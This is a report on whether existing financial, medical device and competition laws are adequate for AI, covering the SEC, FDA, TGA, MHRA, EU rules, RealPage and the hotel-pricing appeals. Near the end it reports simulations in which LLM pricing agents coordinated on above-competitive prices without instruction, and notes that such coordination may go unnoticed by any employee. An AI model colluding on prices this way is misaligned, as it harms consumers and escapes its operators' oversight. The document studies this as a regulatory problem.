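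In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that its AI underwriting put Black and Hispanic applicants at risk of unfair treatment and that it had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. The state relied on existing consumer protection and lending law, so the case is some of the better evidence that such law can deal with an AI lending model, though it is only a settlement.

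### A rule the SEC proposed and dropped

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms and stock markets, is the exception here because in 2023 it concluded that existing law was not enough. It was worried about conflicts of interest. For example, a trading app that earns money whenever its users trade could train a model to find the notification that gets each user to trade again. Existing rules require brokers to act in a customer's best interest when they make a recommendation, but a cheerful message about a rising share price may not count as a recommendation.

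In July 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to look for cases where such technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, and then to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. The industry objected that the definition of the technology was so broad that it could include an ordinary spreadsheet, and that the SEC already had rules on conflicts. The first objection was strong, because a rule that covers nearly every calculation gives firms little idea of what to worry about.

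The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said it did not intend to issue final rules. It made no finding that existing rules address the conflict it had described two years earlier. The agency had new leadership by then, which explains the withdrawal better than any new evidence about trading apps.

Existing securities law has worked on the simpler problem of false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. The SEC needed no new legal theory, because lying to investors about AI is much like lying to them about anything else. Existing law is harder to apply to an app that is truthfully described but quietly learns how to make people trade too much.

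### An outcome for each regulator

| Regulator | What it said | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FCA | The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime can handle AI risks | Not yet tested. It has added guidance, but no AI case has established a breach and remedied the harm. |
| Bank of England and PRA | Technology-neutral principles, including SS1/23, capture banks' use of AI | Not yet tested. Most of the evidence is in confidential supervision. |
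| Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC | The 2011 model guidance was part of the answer to AI | Withdrawn for generative AI and agents. The general banking standards that remain are not yet tested on them. |
| NCUA | Existing powers and guidance are the basis for overseeing AI | Failed for AI that credit unions buy from suppliers, which the NCUA had no power to examine when the GAO reported in 2025. |
| CFPB | Lenders must explain refusals whatever model they use | Not yet tested as a whole. The duty applies, but its adequacy for opaque models is unproven. |
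| SEC | Existing law needed an addition (2023), then no final rule (2025) | Not yet tested on conflicts of interest. Settlements over false claims about AI are weak evidence that the law holds there. |

The American bank regulators' judgment is the hardest to classify. It would be too harsh to say it failed, because no court ruled against them and their powers did not fall short. They had told banks for years that a particular method was relevant to AI, but when AI changed, they decided the method no longer fitted. The 2018 speech was a reliable guide to the lending models of its time, but not to the chatbots of 2026.

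## Was medical device law enough for AI?

Medical device regulators assess individual products, and usually review the riskier ones before any patient uses them, whereas financial regulators license a firm and then supervise how it behaves. Device law ought to be better placed than financial law to deal with AI, because the regulator can keep a product off the market without waiting for complaints. This advantage depends on the regulator knowing which software is a medical device, and on the approved product still being the one patients get a year later.

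### How software becomes a medical device

Whether software is a medical device depends on its *intended purpose*, the use its maker states for it. For example, software that finds dark spots in photographs of skin is a medical device if the company sells it to doctors for picking out possible melanomas, but not if it sells the same code to portrait photographers for retouching.

According to the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, AI software is a device when its maker intends it to treat, diagnose, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. The FDA calls this purpose the software's "intended use". A disclaimer on the label doesn't necessarily determine the intended use. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024),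 an FDA briefing for its outside advisers, explains that a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can also show what the maker intends.

Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a medical device, including programs for hospital administration, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle, and for certain limited kinds of clinical decision support. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the law against some low-risk products that do meet the definition, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. A health app can therefore avoid regulation in either way, and its users would have trouble telling which one applies.

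For products it does regulate, the FDA bases the level of review on risk. Makers of most moderate-risk devices show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate, and the FDA then "clears" it. High-risk devices need approval, which requires a fuller review of evidence about the device itself.

Both routes make most sense for a product that stays the same. If a hip implant passes its tests, the next thousand implants from the same production line should be much like it. The FDA extended this logic to software by clearing mainly "locked" algorithms, which give the same result every time for the same input and do not change with use. A maker had to file a new submission for any change to its algorithm that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

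### The 2019 admission and the 2022 statute

In the 2019 paper, the FDA wrote that the traditional system of device regulation "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies", and that it might need additional powers from Congress to carry out its proposed solution. That is close to the opposite of what the FCA said about its own rules in 2024. The FDA was questioning whether device law was sufficient, since nobody doubted that it applied to this software.

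Medical device law was strong enough to let the FDA insist on reviewing every significant change, but this discouraged companies from improving their software. A company that discovered its software was missing tumours in older patients might have a better version ready within weeks, but would then have to prepare a submission and wait. It might be tempted to save up several fixes for one submission, while patients continued to get the version with the known fault.

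The FDA proposed to review the changes in advance. A maker would describe what it expected to change and how it would retrain, test and release each new version. If the FDA accepted this *predetermined change control plan*, the maker could carry out those changes without asking again. The agency limited what a plan could cover. For example, software that helps manage the healing of scars could not become software that diagnoses melanoma, because a mistake would be far more dangerous.

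The first such plans appeared as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress had not yet authorised them, which suggests that the old law was a little more flexible than the FDA had feared. Congress removed the doubt in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4* now lets a maker skip a new submission if a change is consistent with a plan the FDA has accepted. The device must be safe and effective without the change, so a company can't use a plan to launch a poor product and promise to fix it later.

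When a company asks the FDA to clear a new product by comparison with an old one, the statute also sensibly lets it cite only the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one the maker later changed under a plan. Otherwise each product could differ slightly from the last until the newest had little in common with anything the agency had examined.

Guidance took longer. The FDA published a draft in April 2023 and a final text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. It issued the current version in August 2025. More than five years passed between the FDA's admission and its final guidance on the solution.

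### A change plan for a mammogram reader

On 21 May 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared BAC, a program made by the American company DeepHealth, together with its change plan. The software marks calcium deposits in the arteries of the breast on screening mammograms. These deposits are associated with heart disease and are not a sign of cancer. A physician reads the same images and makes the decision.

DeepHealth tested the software on cases from 37 American clinical sites. On ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, it found 96% of the 150 cases with deposits, missing about six. It correctly passed 88.4% of the 700 cases without deposits and raised about 81 false alarms.

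The plan authorises two kinds of change. DeepHealth may extend the software to more mammography machines, from a list of GE, Siemens and Fujifilm models. It may also update the AI models to improve overall performance, represent particular groups of patients better, or correct a decline in accuracy over time. For either change, it must train, tune and lock the new version, then test it with the same protocols and pass marks it used to get the original clearance. If the new version meets every requirement, DeepHealth can release it and update the user manual with the new performance figures.

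| Possible change | What DeepHealth would have to do |
|---|---|
| Support a Siemens machine on the list | Test the new version against the original pass marks, release it and update the manual |
| Retrain the model because its accuracy has slipped | The same |
| Support a machine that is not on the list | Make a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| Look for breast cancer as well | Make a new submission, because the intended use is different |

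If DeepHealth made a change that needed a submission and didn't file one, it would be breaking federal law. So under the plan, the FDA still controls which changes the company can make without a submission, but trusts it to test those changes honestly.

The plan is only as good as those tests. DeepHealth reported similar performance trends across racial and ethnic groups, but in the two-dimensional test it did not know the race of 87% of the patients, and it knew the ethnicity of only one. The test included 14 Black women known to have deposits, so one missed case would have changed that group's detection rate by seven percentage points. If the company tests its updates on similar data, an update could make the software worse for one group of women and still pass.

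Another company has published the results of carrying out a plan. IMVARIA makes Fibresolve, which reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious scarring of the lungs. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared the version the FDA had authorised with an update that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA. They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The original found 34 of the 83, and the update found 37. False alarms fell from 29 to 26.

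The improvement could be due to chance, but the plan required only evidence that the update was no more than ten percentage points worse than the original. The plausible range for the change in detection ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. If the results had been reversed, with the update finding three fewer patients, the range would have extended to 9.1 points worse and the update would still have passed. Some margin is reasonable, because a small study can't rule out every slight decline. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues compared the update with the originally authorised version, which at least prevents a company from losing a few points with each release. Reusing the same patients makes the comparison fair, but developers who already know how the first version did on them are no longer working completely blind.

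Few companies use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). They could not identify why more companies don't use them. It may be because a maker has to know what it will want to change, and many probably don't.

Medical device law was enough for conventional AI devices only after Congress amended it. This doesn't count against the FDA, which had pointed out the gap itself. But the amendment solved a narrower problem than the one in the 2019 paper, which was largely about software that keeps learning while patients use it. Companies can now sell a series of fixed products with less paperwork between them, but DeepHealth still has to lock each new version before release. In November 2024 the FDA had still not authorised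 any device that keeps learning in use, so device law remains untested on such products.

### Why generative AI is harder to approve

BAC answers one question about one kind of picture, so 850 cases give a fairly good idea of how well it works. A chatbot can receive any question in any wording, and may answer the same question differently when asked again. The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI in November 2024 and again in November 2025, when the meeting was about devices for mental health.

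In its briefing for the first meeting, the FDA wrote that parts of its law, such as the definition of a device, apply straightforwardly to generative AI, and that other parts are "more challenging" to apply. It gave the example of an app in which users enter a herb and a drug and get a summary of known interactions. The FDA treats such an app as low-risk and generally doesn't enforce device rules against it. If the maker rebuilt the app with generative AI for the same stated purpose, the app might also recommend a different combination of herb and drug. That would be treatment advice, which the FDA does regulate, so the maker's intention would no longer be a good guide to what the product does.

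The FDA generally doesn't regard general-purpose AI models as medical devices, because their providers don't offer them for a specific medical use. A company that builds a medical product on one is responsible for the finished device, but it may know as little about the model, and have as little control over updates, as a bank that buys a chatbot.

The FDA returned to these problems on 18 August 2026 in another discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, quotes the agency as saying that methods for software with fixed outputs "may not be appropriate" for these devices. The range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test a representative sample.

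The FDA proposed judging risk by how much the software does on its own and what happens if it is wrong. The software would first take standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour, then show that it can work with real patients or realistic substitutes, for instance by running silently alongside doctors. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if products were monitored more closely afterwards.

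That trade is attractive for a product that nobody can test exhaustively, but it means that some of the learning happens on patients. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them in practice. She thinks the proposed testing before sale fits within existing processes, but that the monitoring afterwards may need new powers. She also points out that a maker can't set a pass mark until it has specified what the device should do, and that the FDA did not discuss how to write such a specification for software whose answers vary.

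The FDA suggested that providers of general-purpose models could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, and that device makers could then cite this information with the provider's permission. The FDA is in a stronger position here than the American credit union regulator because it can refuse to clear a device if the maker can't produce enough evidence. That gives device makers a reason to choose a provider that cooperates.

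The FDA stated that it did not intend the paper to address whether its existing legal authority is enough, so it has not judged whether existing law covers generative AI. Companies had until 19 October to comment on the paper. Adaptive AI was in much the same position in 2019, and Covington notes that formal policy for it took years.

### The first device with a language model

The FDA has nevertheless cleared a device that talks to patients through a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. UpDoc's device helps adults with diabetes adjust their insulin. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, dates the clearance to 23 December 2025, six months before UpDoc announced it. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) attributes the claim that the device is the first of its kind to UpDoc itself.

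The product's design explains how it was cleared. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a treatment plan set by the patient's own doctor. The FDA cleared the product in the same category as drug dose calculators. It could test the dose calculation with its existing methods because that part of the product is conventional software.

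This is good evidence that existing law can accommodate a language model in a limited role. The conversation still carries some risk. If a patient reports a blood sugar of 115 and the model records 150, the algorithm will calculate the dose for 150. But a maker can test how often that happens, which is much easier than testing every piece of medical advice a chatbot might give. We can't infer much from UpDoc's clearance about whether the FDA could approve an AI therapist, because there the conversation is the treatment.

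### Health chatbots and the January 2026 guidance

Many more people will ask a general chatbot medical questions than will ever use UpDoc. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his left arm has been numb since the morning, and it answers that he probably slept on it badly. The FDA would expect to review software sold for diagnosing numb arms. But the law starts from what a company intends to sell, so the chatbot's provider can say that it offers general information and does not intend to diagnose anybody, even though the answer sounds like a diagnosis.

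The provider's argument is not conclusive, because the FDA can look at design and distribution too. In its 2024 briefing, the FDA listed software that gives patients specific diagnoses or treatment recommendations among the devices it focuses on. The argument also weakens as a product becomes more obviously medical. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI unveiled ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, which it says is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. McCarty (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that generative AI had until then largely escaped the FDA, and that this product could change that. Seven months later, the agency acknowledged in its discussion paper that some generative AI functions in healthcare may fall outside its oversight but, as Covington complains, did not say which.

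The day before ChatGPT Health launched, the FDA relaxed its guidance on two related kinds of product: clinical decision support software, which advises health professionals, and general wellness products. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, and will not focus its oversight on some wellness products that measure things like blood pressure or blood glucose.

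There is a reasonable case for the first change. If only one treatment is appropriate, making software list three to avoid regulation does not make it safer, and a doctor can check a single recommendation. But the FDA had read the same statutory text differently in 2022. In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute identifies two uses in radiology where the agency had reversed its position. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the FDA made changes of this size without asking for public comment.

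Lawyers disagree about how much the changes matter. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that they are not wholesale revisions, which seems right for the guidance as a whole. But the difference is large for an individual product that no longer needs review. Its maker no longer has to show the FDA any performance figures, so if the software is worse than the doctors who rely on it, the agency is unlikely to find out from the company. The decision support exclusion covers only tools for professionals, so a chatbot for patients would need some other basis for falling outside medical device law.

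Individual states are making their own arrangements. In early 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic pilot an AI system that renews certain routine prescriptions, under a programme that relaxes state rules for AI trials. Utah can decide who may renew prescriptions in the state, but it cannot change the federal definition of a medical device.

The FDA's law is not yet tested on consumer health chatbots. Even applicability, usually the easiest of the three claims to establish, is unsettled.

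### Australia and the UK

Australia's medicines and devices regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), reviewed its own law and published the results in July 2025 as *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence*. The TGA found the existing framework broadly suitable for AI but wanted targeted reforms, according to MinterEllison's *TGA publishes consultation findings*. Its 14 findings included calls for a review of digital scribes and an urgent review of digital mental health tools. The consultation received 53 responses, which is enough to identify the industry's concerns but not to show how patients fare.

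Digital scribes illustrate the difficulty. A scribe listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes, which is clerical work. The Medical Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review* quotes the TGA's finding that scribes frequently also offered diagnoses and treatment options. In the TGA's view, that makes them medical devices, which need its approval before sale. An automatic update could therefore turn a clinic's lawful note-taker into an unapproved medical device without anyone at the clinic deciding to change it.

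The TGA was right that its law covers these products. But if unapproved scribes were frequently suggesting diagnoses, the approval requirement had not kept them off the market. The TGA has since published guidance on scribes and made AI software a focus of its compliance work, and vendors welcomed the clarity. Chambers' *Ensuring healthy levels of AI regulation* notes that the TGA gave no timetable for changing the legislation. The TGA's judgment is not yet tested, and the first useful evidence would be a count of the scribes that obtained approval, dropped their diagnostic features or left the market.

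In 2024, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) told ministers that it wanted stricter treatment for many AI products in the lowest risk class, where makers can largely certify themselves. It also runs AI Airlock, a scheme for testing how to regulate particular AI devices. It has since set up an outside body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, to advise on a new framework.

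The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses between December 2025 and February 2026. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient. People content with a law rarely write in about it, so the figure probably exaggerates discontent. Still, most health respondents said their rules were not enough, whereas those who wrote to Mills about finance had mostly asked for clarity.

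The commission published its final report on 10 September 2026, according to *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) by HSSIB, England's health safety investigators. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* describes one of its proposals, named after the plates that learner drivers display. An AI product would get a limited authorisation first and earn a fuller one in stages. The idea has a lot in common with the FDA's plan to examine AI like a medical student, and it has the same weakness, since someone has to monitor the product in use. Hospitals would need the time and data to notice when a product was doing badly, and a regulator would have to be willing to withdraw a popular product's authorisation.

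These are recommendations to the government, so the version of British device law the commission wants has not yet been tested. The MHRA's decision to commission a new framework suggests that it does not expect the current one to be sufficient for long.

### Two laws for one device in the EU

The European Union has chosen to apply both its device regulations and its AI Act to the same products. The device regulations, the MDR for medical devices and the IVDR for laboratory and other diagnostic tests, already require makers of riskier products to get an assessment from an independent body. The AI Act classifies AI in those products as high-risk and adds further requirements. Only a narrow group of devices that makers can certify themselves may avoid the high-risk classification, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

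Device makers campaigned for a single route through device law, and the European Parliament proposed a version of it. Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026) makes a good case for this route. It argues that the device regulations already provide for assessors, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale, so regulators could deal with many AI problems by adding targeted guidance. The law firm concedes that the AI Act deals more expressly with bias and the quality of training data. This matters because the FDA cleared DeepHealth's software on a test in which most patients' race was unknown. An express rule on data would make it harder for a maker to address missing data in only a sentence, though it would not create records that hospitals never kept.

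EU negotiators reached a provisional deal in May 2026 that kept medical devices under both laws. Machinery makers got the exemption that device makers had wanted. *AI omnibus* (2026), by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, puts the saving for a typical small manufacturer at up to €600,000 in the first year. That is a lobby group's estimate, but the duplication is real, and 95% of European device companies are small or medium-sized.

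The deal eased the overlap in other ways. A wider delay to the AI Act would postpone its requirements for AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. AI features that only assist users or optimise performance would not automatically count as high-risk, although Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* warns that the effect depends on the final wording. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* explains that the EU can also limit how far the Act applies where device law has similar AI requirements.

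This last provision could eventually give the device makers much of what they asked for. The European Commission has separately proposed writing AI requirements into the MDR and IVDR and making them the main law for AI devices. If legislators agree, device law would be sufficient because they had added to it, which wouldn't show that it was sufficient before. EU device law has not yet been tested as the only law regulating AI devices, although it will have to do most of that job until August 2028.

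## Were competition and consumer laws enough?

Competition and consumer authorities have power over almost every business. The unlicensed chatbot company in the loan example may be outside the FCA's perimeter, but the law on price-fixing and misleading claims still applies to it. These authorities don't license firms or approve products, though, so they mostly have to wait until somebody breaks a prohibition. The prohibitions are broad, and the main American ones date from 1890 and 1914.

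### What the authorities promised in 2024

On 23 July 2024, senior officials from the European Commission, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the US Justice Department and the FTC published *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). It named three main risks: a few companies might control the chips, data and expertise that AI developers need, large digital firms might extend their existing power into AI, and those firms might use partnerships and investments to neutralise challengers. The officials also warned that algorithms could help competitors fix prices "in violation of our competition laws", and that AI could make it easier to deceive consumers.

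The authorities committed to using their "available powers" before such harms became irreversible. They did not claim that those powers were sufficient, and they noted that their powers differed. Their judgment about coverage is modest, since they assumed that the law applies and left open whether it would work. Their promise to act early is bolder, because competition cases often take years.

The authorities rely mainly on three prohibitions:

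- *Agreements between competitors.* Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals agree on prices, courts condemn the agreement without asking whether it did any damage. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which requires evidence of harm to competition. The British and EU prohibitions also cover "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination.
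- *Abuse of a dominant position.* Under Article 102 of the EU's main treaty, a company may be dominant but may not misuse its position, for example by shutting out rivals. The regulator has to establish both the dominance and the abuse.
- *Unfair or deceptive practices.* Section 5 of the US FTC Act prohibits both. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh.

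### How one pricing tool can raise two rents

Suppose two landlords own neighbouring blocks, each with 120 similar apartments. If both charge $1,500 a month, each lets 105. If only one raises the rent to $1,800, that landlord loses 21 tenants, six of whom move next door. If both raise it, each loses only 15, because tenants can no longer save money by moving next door.

| Monthly rents | First landlord | Second landlord |
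|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1,500 | 105 tenants, $157,500 | 105 tenants, $157,500 |
| Only the first charges $1,800 | 84 tenants, $151,200 | 111 tenants, $166,500 |
| Both charge $1,800 | 90 tenants, $162,000 | 90 tenants, $162,000 |

A landlord who raises the rent alone loses $6,300 a month, so neither wants to go first. Even if both charged $1,800, each could earn another $4,500 by going back to $1,500 and taking some of the other's tenants. This temptation to undercut keeps the rents down.

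Now suppose both landlords license the same pricing tool, separately and without discussing it. The tool tests higher rents in both blocks at once, and each block loses 15 tenants. It calculates that $1,800 is the better rent for each client and recommends it to both. Each landlord's income rises, and neither finds out that undercutting the other would have earned even more. The 180 remaining tenants pay an extra $54,000 a month in total, and another 30 apartments are empty.

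If the landlords had fixed the same rents over the phone, they would have committed a crime. When they use the tool instead, the tenants are just as badly off but can't point to an agreement between the landlords. Dropping the requirement for an agreement would be hard, because sellers have to be able to look at their rivals' prices and respond to them. A judge would also struggle to write an order requiring a landlord to set rents as if it knew nothing about the market.

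### The RealPage settlement

The best-known American case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In a 2022 ProPublica investigation, legal experts said the software could lead to cartel-like behaviour. The US government sued the company in August 2024 and later added six large landlords to the case.

The government could allege more than the tenants in the example could. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage's software relied on confidential information from competing landlords and that some of its features limited rent cuts. It also alleged that RealPage hosted meetings where rival property managers shared sensitive information.

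RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. It must stop using competitors' confidential data when its software recommends a rent, and any confidential data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. Its models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts or aligned landlords' prices, and stop surveying the market for confidential information. It must accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government with its case against the landlords.

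These terms deal well with the exchange of current confidential information. They might not entirely prevent what happened in the example, because a model trained on year-old data could still learn that fewer tenants leave when all the rents rise together. The limit on geography makes this less likely, since tenants usually choose between neighbouring blocks and a statewide model would capture little of that choice.

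A federal judge approved the Justice Department's antitrust settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage had consented without a trial and without admitting anything (Justice Department, *Proposed Final Judgment*, 2025). The company paid no fine, and the deal left lawsuits by state attorneys general and renters unresolved (CRE Daily, *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*). LivCor, one of the landlords, settled in June 2026, also with no finding of wrongdoing (Colorado Attorney General, *LivCor Consent Judgment*, 2026).

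RealPage says its data has historically pushed rents down. The Real Deal's *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ* (2025) reports that the company believes the settlement will "bless" the legality of its product. The settlement changes how RealPage works, which guidance could not have done. But no court decided whether the old product was illegal, so the case doesn't establish that existing law covers it.

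### Two appeals about the same hotel software

Two appeal courts have since considered claims about pricing software from the same company, Cendyn, and reached opposite results. The first case was about hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that received room price recommendations from the software. The guests who sued alleged that Cendyn advertised a 90% acceptance rate for its recommendations.

In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, ruled for the hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. The guests had claimed that the hotels agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices. They dropped that claim on appeal, possibly because the hotels had adopted the software one at a time over a decade. Their remaining argument was that the separate licences, taken together, had pushed up prices.

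The judges answered that a licence to use software is an ordinary purchase. They compared it to several hotels hiring the same market research firm. The hotels might all learn that guests would pay for a late checkout and start charging for one, but they would still want to win customers from each other. Higher prices alone did not show that the licences had restrained competition.

This comparison is convincing if each hotel decides for itself how to use what it learns, but less so if the hotels accept nearly every price the vendor suggests, because a research firm doesn't set room rates. The court replied that a hotel might follow the advice out of trust, and that the licence did not require it to. The judges left open whether their analysis would have changed if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others, and what would happen if a firm handed over binding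 control of its prices.

In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, the American Antitrust Institute objected that the ruling would exempt the shared use of pricing software from antitrust scrutiny, despite a consensus among experts that such use can raise prices. The institute advocates stronger enforcement, but it is right that the ruling ended the case before anyone examined what the software had done to prices. In April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). Declining a case doesn't mean the justices agree with the ruling.

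In the second case, guests sued over pricing software used by six casino-hotels in Atlantic City. A lower court dismissed the lawsuit, but on 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and two neighbouring states, revived it. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the guests had alleged that the software processed each hotel's non-public data "along with" its competitors' data. The lower court had found no claim in the complaint that the hotels' data was pooled. MLex's *Atlantic City hotel operators must face US antitrust case, appeals court rules* (2026) quotes the appeal judges as saying that the lower court had not adequately considered the "complexity and novelty of dynamic pricing algorithms".

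Lawyers disagree about how much the rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a potential conflict that the Supreme Court might have to resolve. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* treats the alleged pooling of confidential data as an important factor. The alleged pooling probably explains much of the difference between the rulings, since the western judges had expressly set that question aside. The Atlantic City guests still have to prove their allegations. Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) notes that several lower courts have dismissed claims about pricing software.

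US authorities had argued for a broader reading of the law, under which competitors can break Section 1 by using common software for starting prices, even if their final prices differ (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing*, 2025). On this view, competitors can violate the law by each signing up after a vendor proposes that they all join in. The Ninth Circuit never ruled on whether signing up can amount to an agreement, because the guests had dropped that claim.

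How well the judgment that existing law covers algorithmic pricing holds up therefore depends on how the software handles competitors' data. The judgment is not yet tested for software that pools rivals' confidential information, although the Third Circuit's ruling is encouraging for the authorities. For competitors who independently buy the same software and keep their data separate, the judgment is closer to having failed, at least in the Ninth Circuit, because of that court's ruling. Calling this a failure assumes that the practice is harmful, but prices in Las Vegas might have risen because the software accurately predicted when the city would be full.

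### New York and California change their laws

State legislators acted before these appeals finished. Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* describes legislatures, courts and enforcers all moving rapidly. New York and California passed laws in October 2025 that changed different parts of the test.

New York's law prohibits residential landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses prices or lease terms from several owners. A landlord can therefore break the law without dealing with another landlord. In the example, both landlords would risk liability once they knew, or recklessly ignored, how the tool worked.

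California's law covers every industry but is more cautious. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was arguably illegal already. The new parts are a ban on coercing anyone to adopt an algorithm's price, and an easier first stage for lawsuits under the state's antitrust law. Plaintiffs need to show that an agreement is plausible, but don't have to rule out the possibility that the competitors acted independently. Many lawsuits over pricing software fail at this stage, before the plaintiffs can see the companies' documents.

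The two laws are good evidence that legislators saw a gap, though not quite the same one. New York's legislators doubted that the old law covered the conduct. California's seem to have been more worried about proof, since the state's main prohibition still requires an agreement. US authorities had been arguing in court that an 1890 law already covered shared algorithms, and if the Atlantic City guests win under that law, the new statutes will look less necessary. The statutes would still help in a case like Las Vegas, where the plaintiffs could not show an agreement or any pooling of confidential information.

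### The CMA on collusion

The CMA's *AI and collusion*, published on 4 March 2026, explained how British law would apply to different kinds of algorithmic coordination. The CMA was more candid about the law's limits than the American authorities had been in court.

| What happens | How the UK ban on anti-competitive agreements applies |
|---|---|
| Rivals agree on prices and use software to carry out the deal | Illegal. In 2016 the CMA found that two online poster sellers had done this on Amazon. |
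| Rivals pass confidential information through a shared tool | It can be illegal, even if the rivals never contact each other directly. |
| Each firm's software reacts predictably to the others, for instance by following price rises and punishing cuts | The ban applies only if the conduct amounts to an agreement or a concerted practice. |
| AI systems told to maximise profit learn to coordinate by themselves | The CMA describes the risk but gives no specific answer. |

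The CMA can also open a market investigation for the last two rows, which lets it remedy a competition problem without establishing that the companies reached any understanding. It could, for example, require the landlords' tool to set each rent separately. This is an advantage over American antitrust law, and the CMA did not need a new AI statute to get it. But a market investigation can take up to two years, and it doesn't lead to fines for what the companies did before.

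It is still unclear how often the situation in the last row occurs. Sara Fish and colleagues, whose simulations the CMA cites, found that pricing agents built on large language models settled on prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. Jussi Keppo and colleagues found that the risk falls when there are more agents and they are more varied. Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that margins in markets with two or three stations rose only where all of them appeared to have adopted pricing software. That is fairly strong evidence that software can weaken competition, but it doesn't show whether anybody broke the law.

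Detection would be difficult in any case. The CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about cartels, which works when someone who knows about a cartel feels guilty or wants the money. The reward is much less useful if two AI systems have learned to coordinate without any employee knowing. The CMA therefore also screens markets for suspicious patterns, using AI among other methods.

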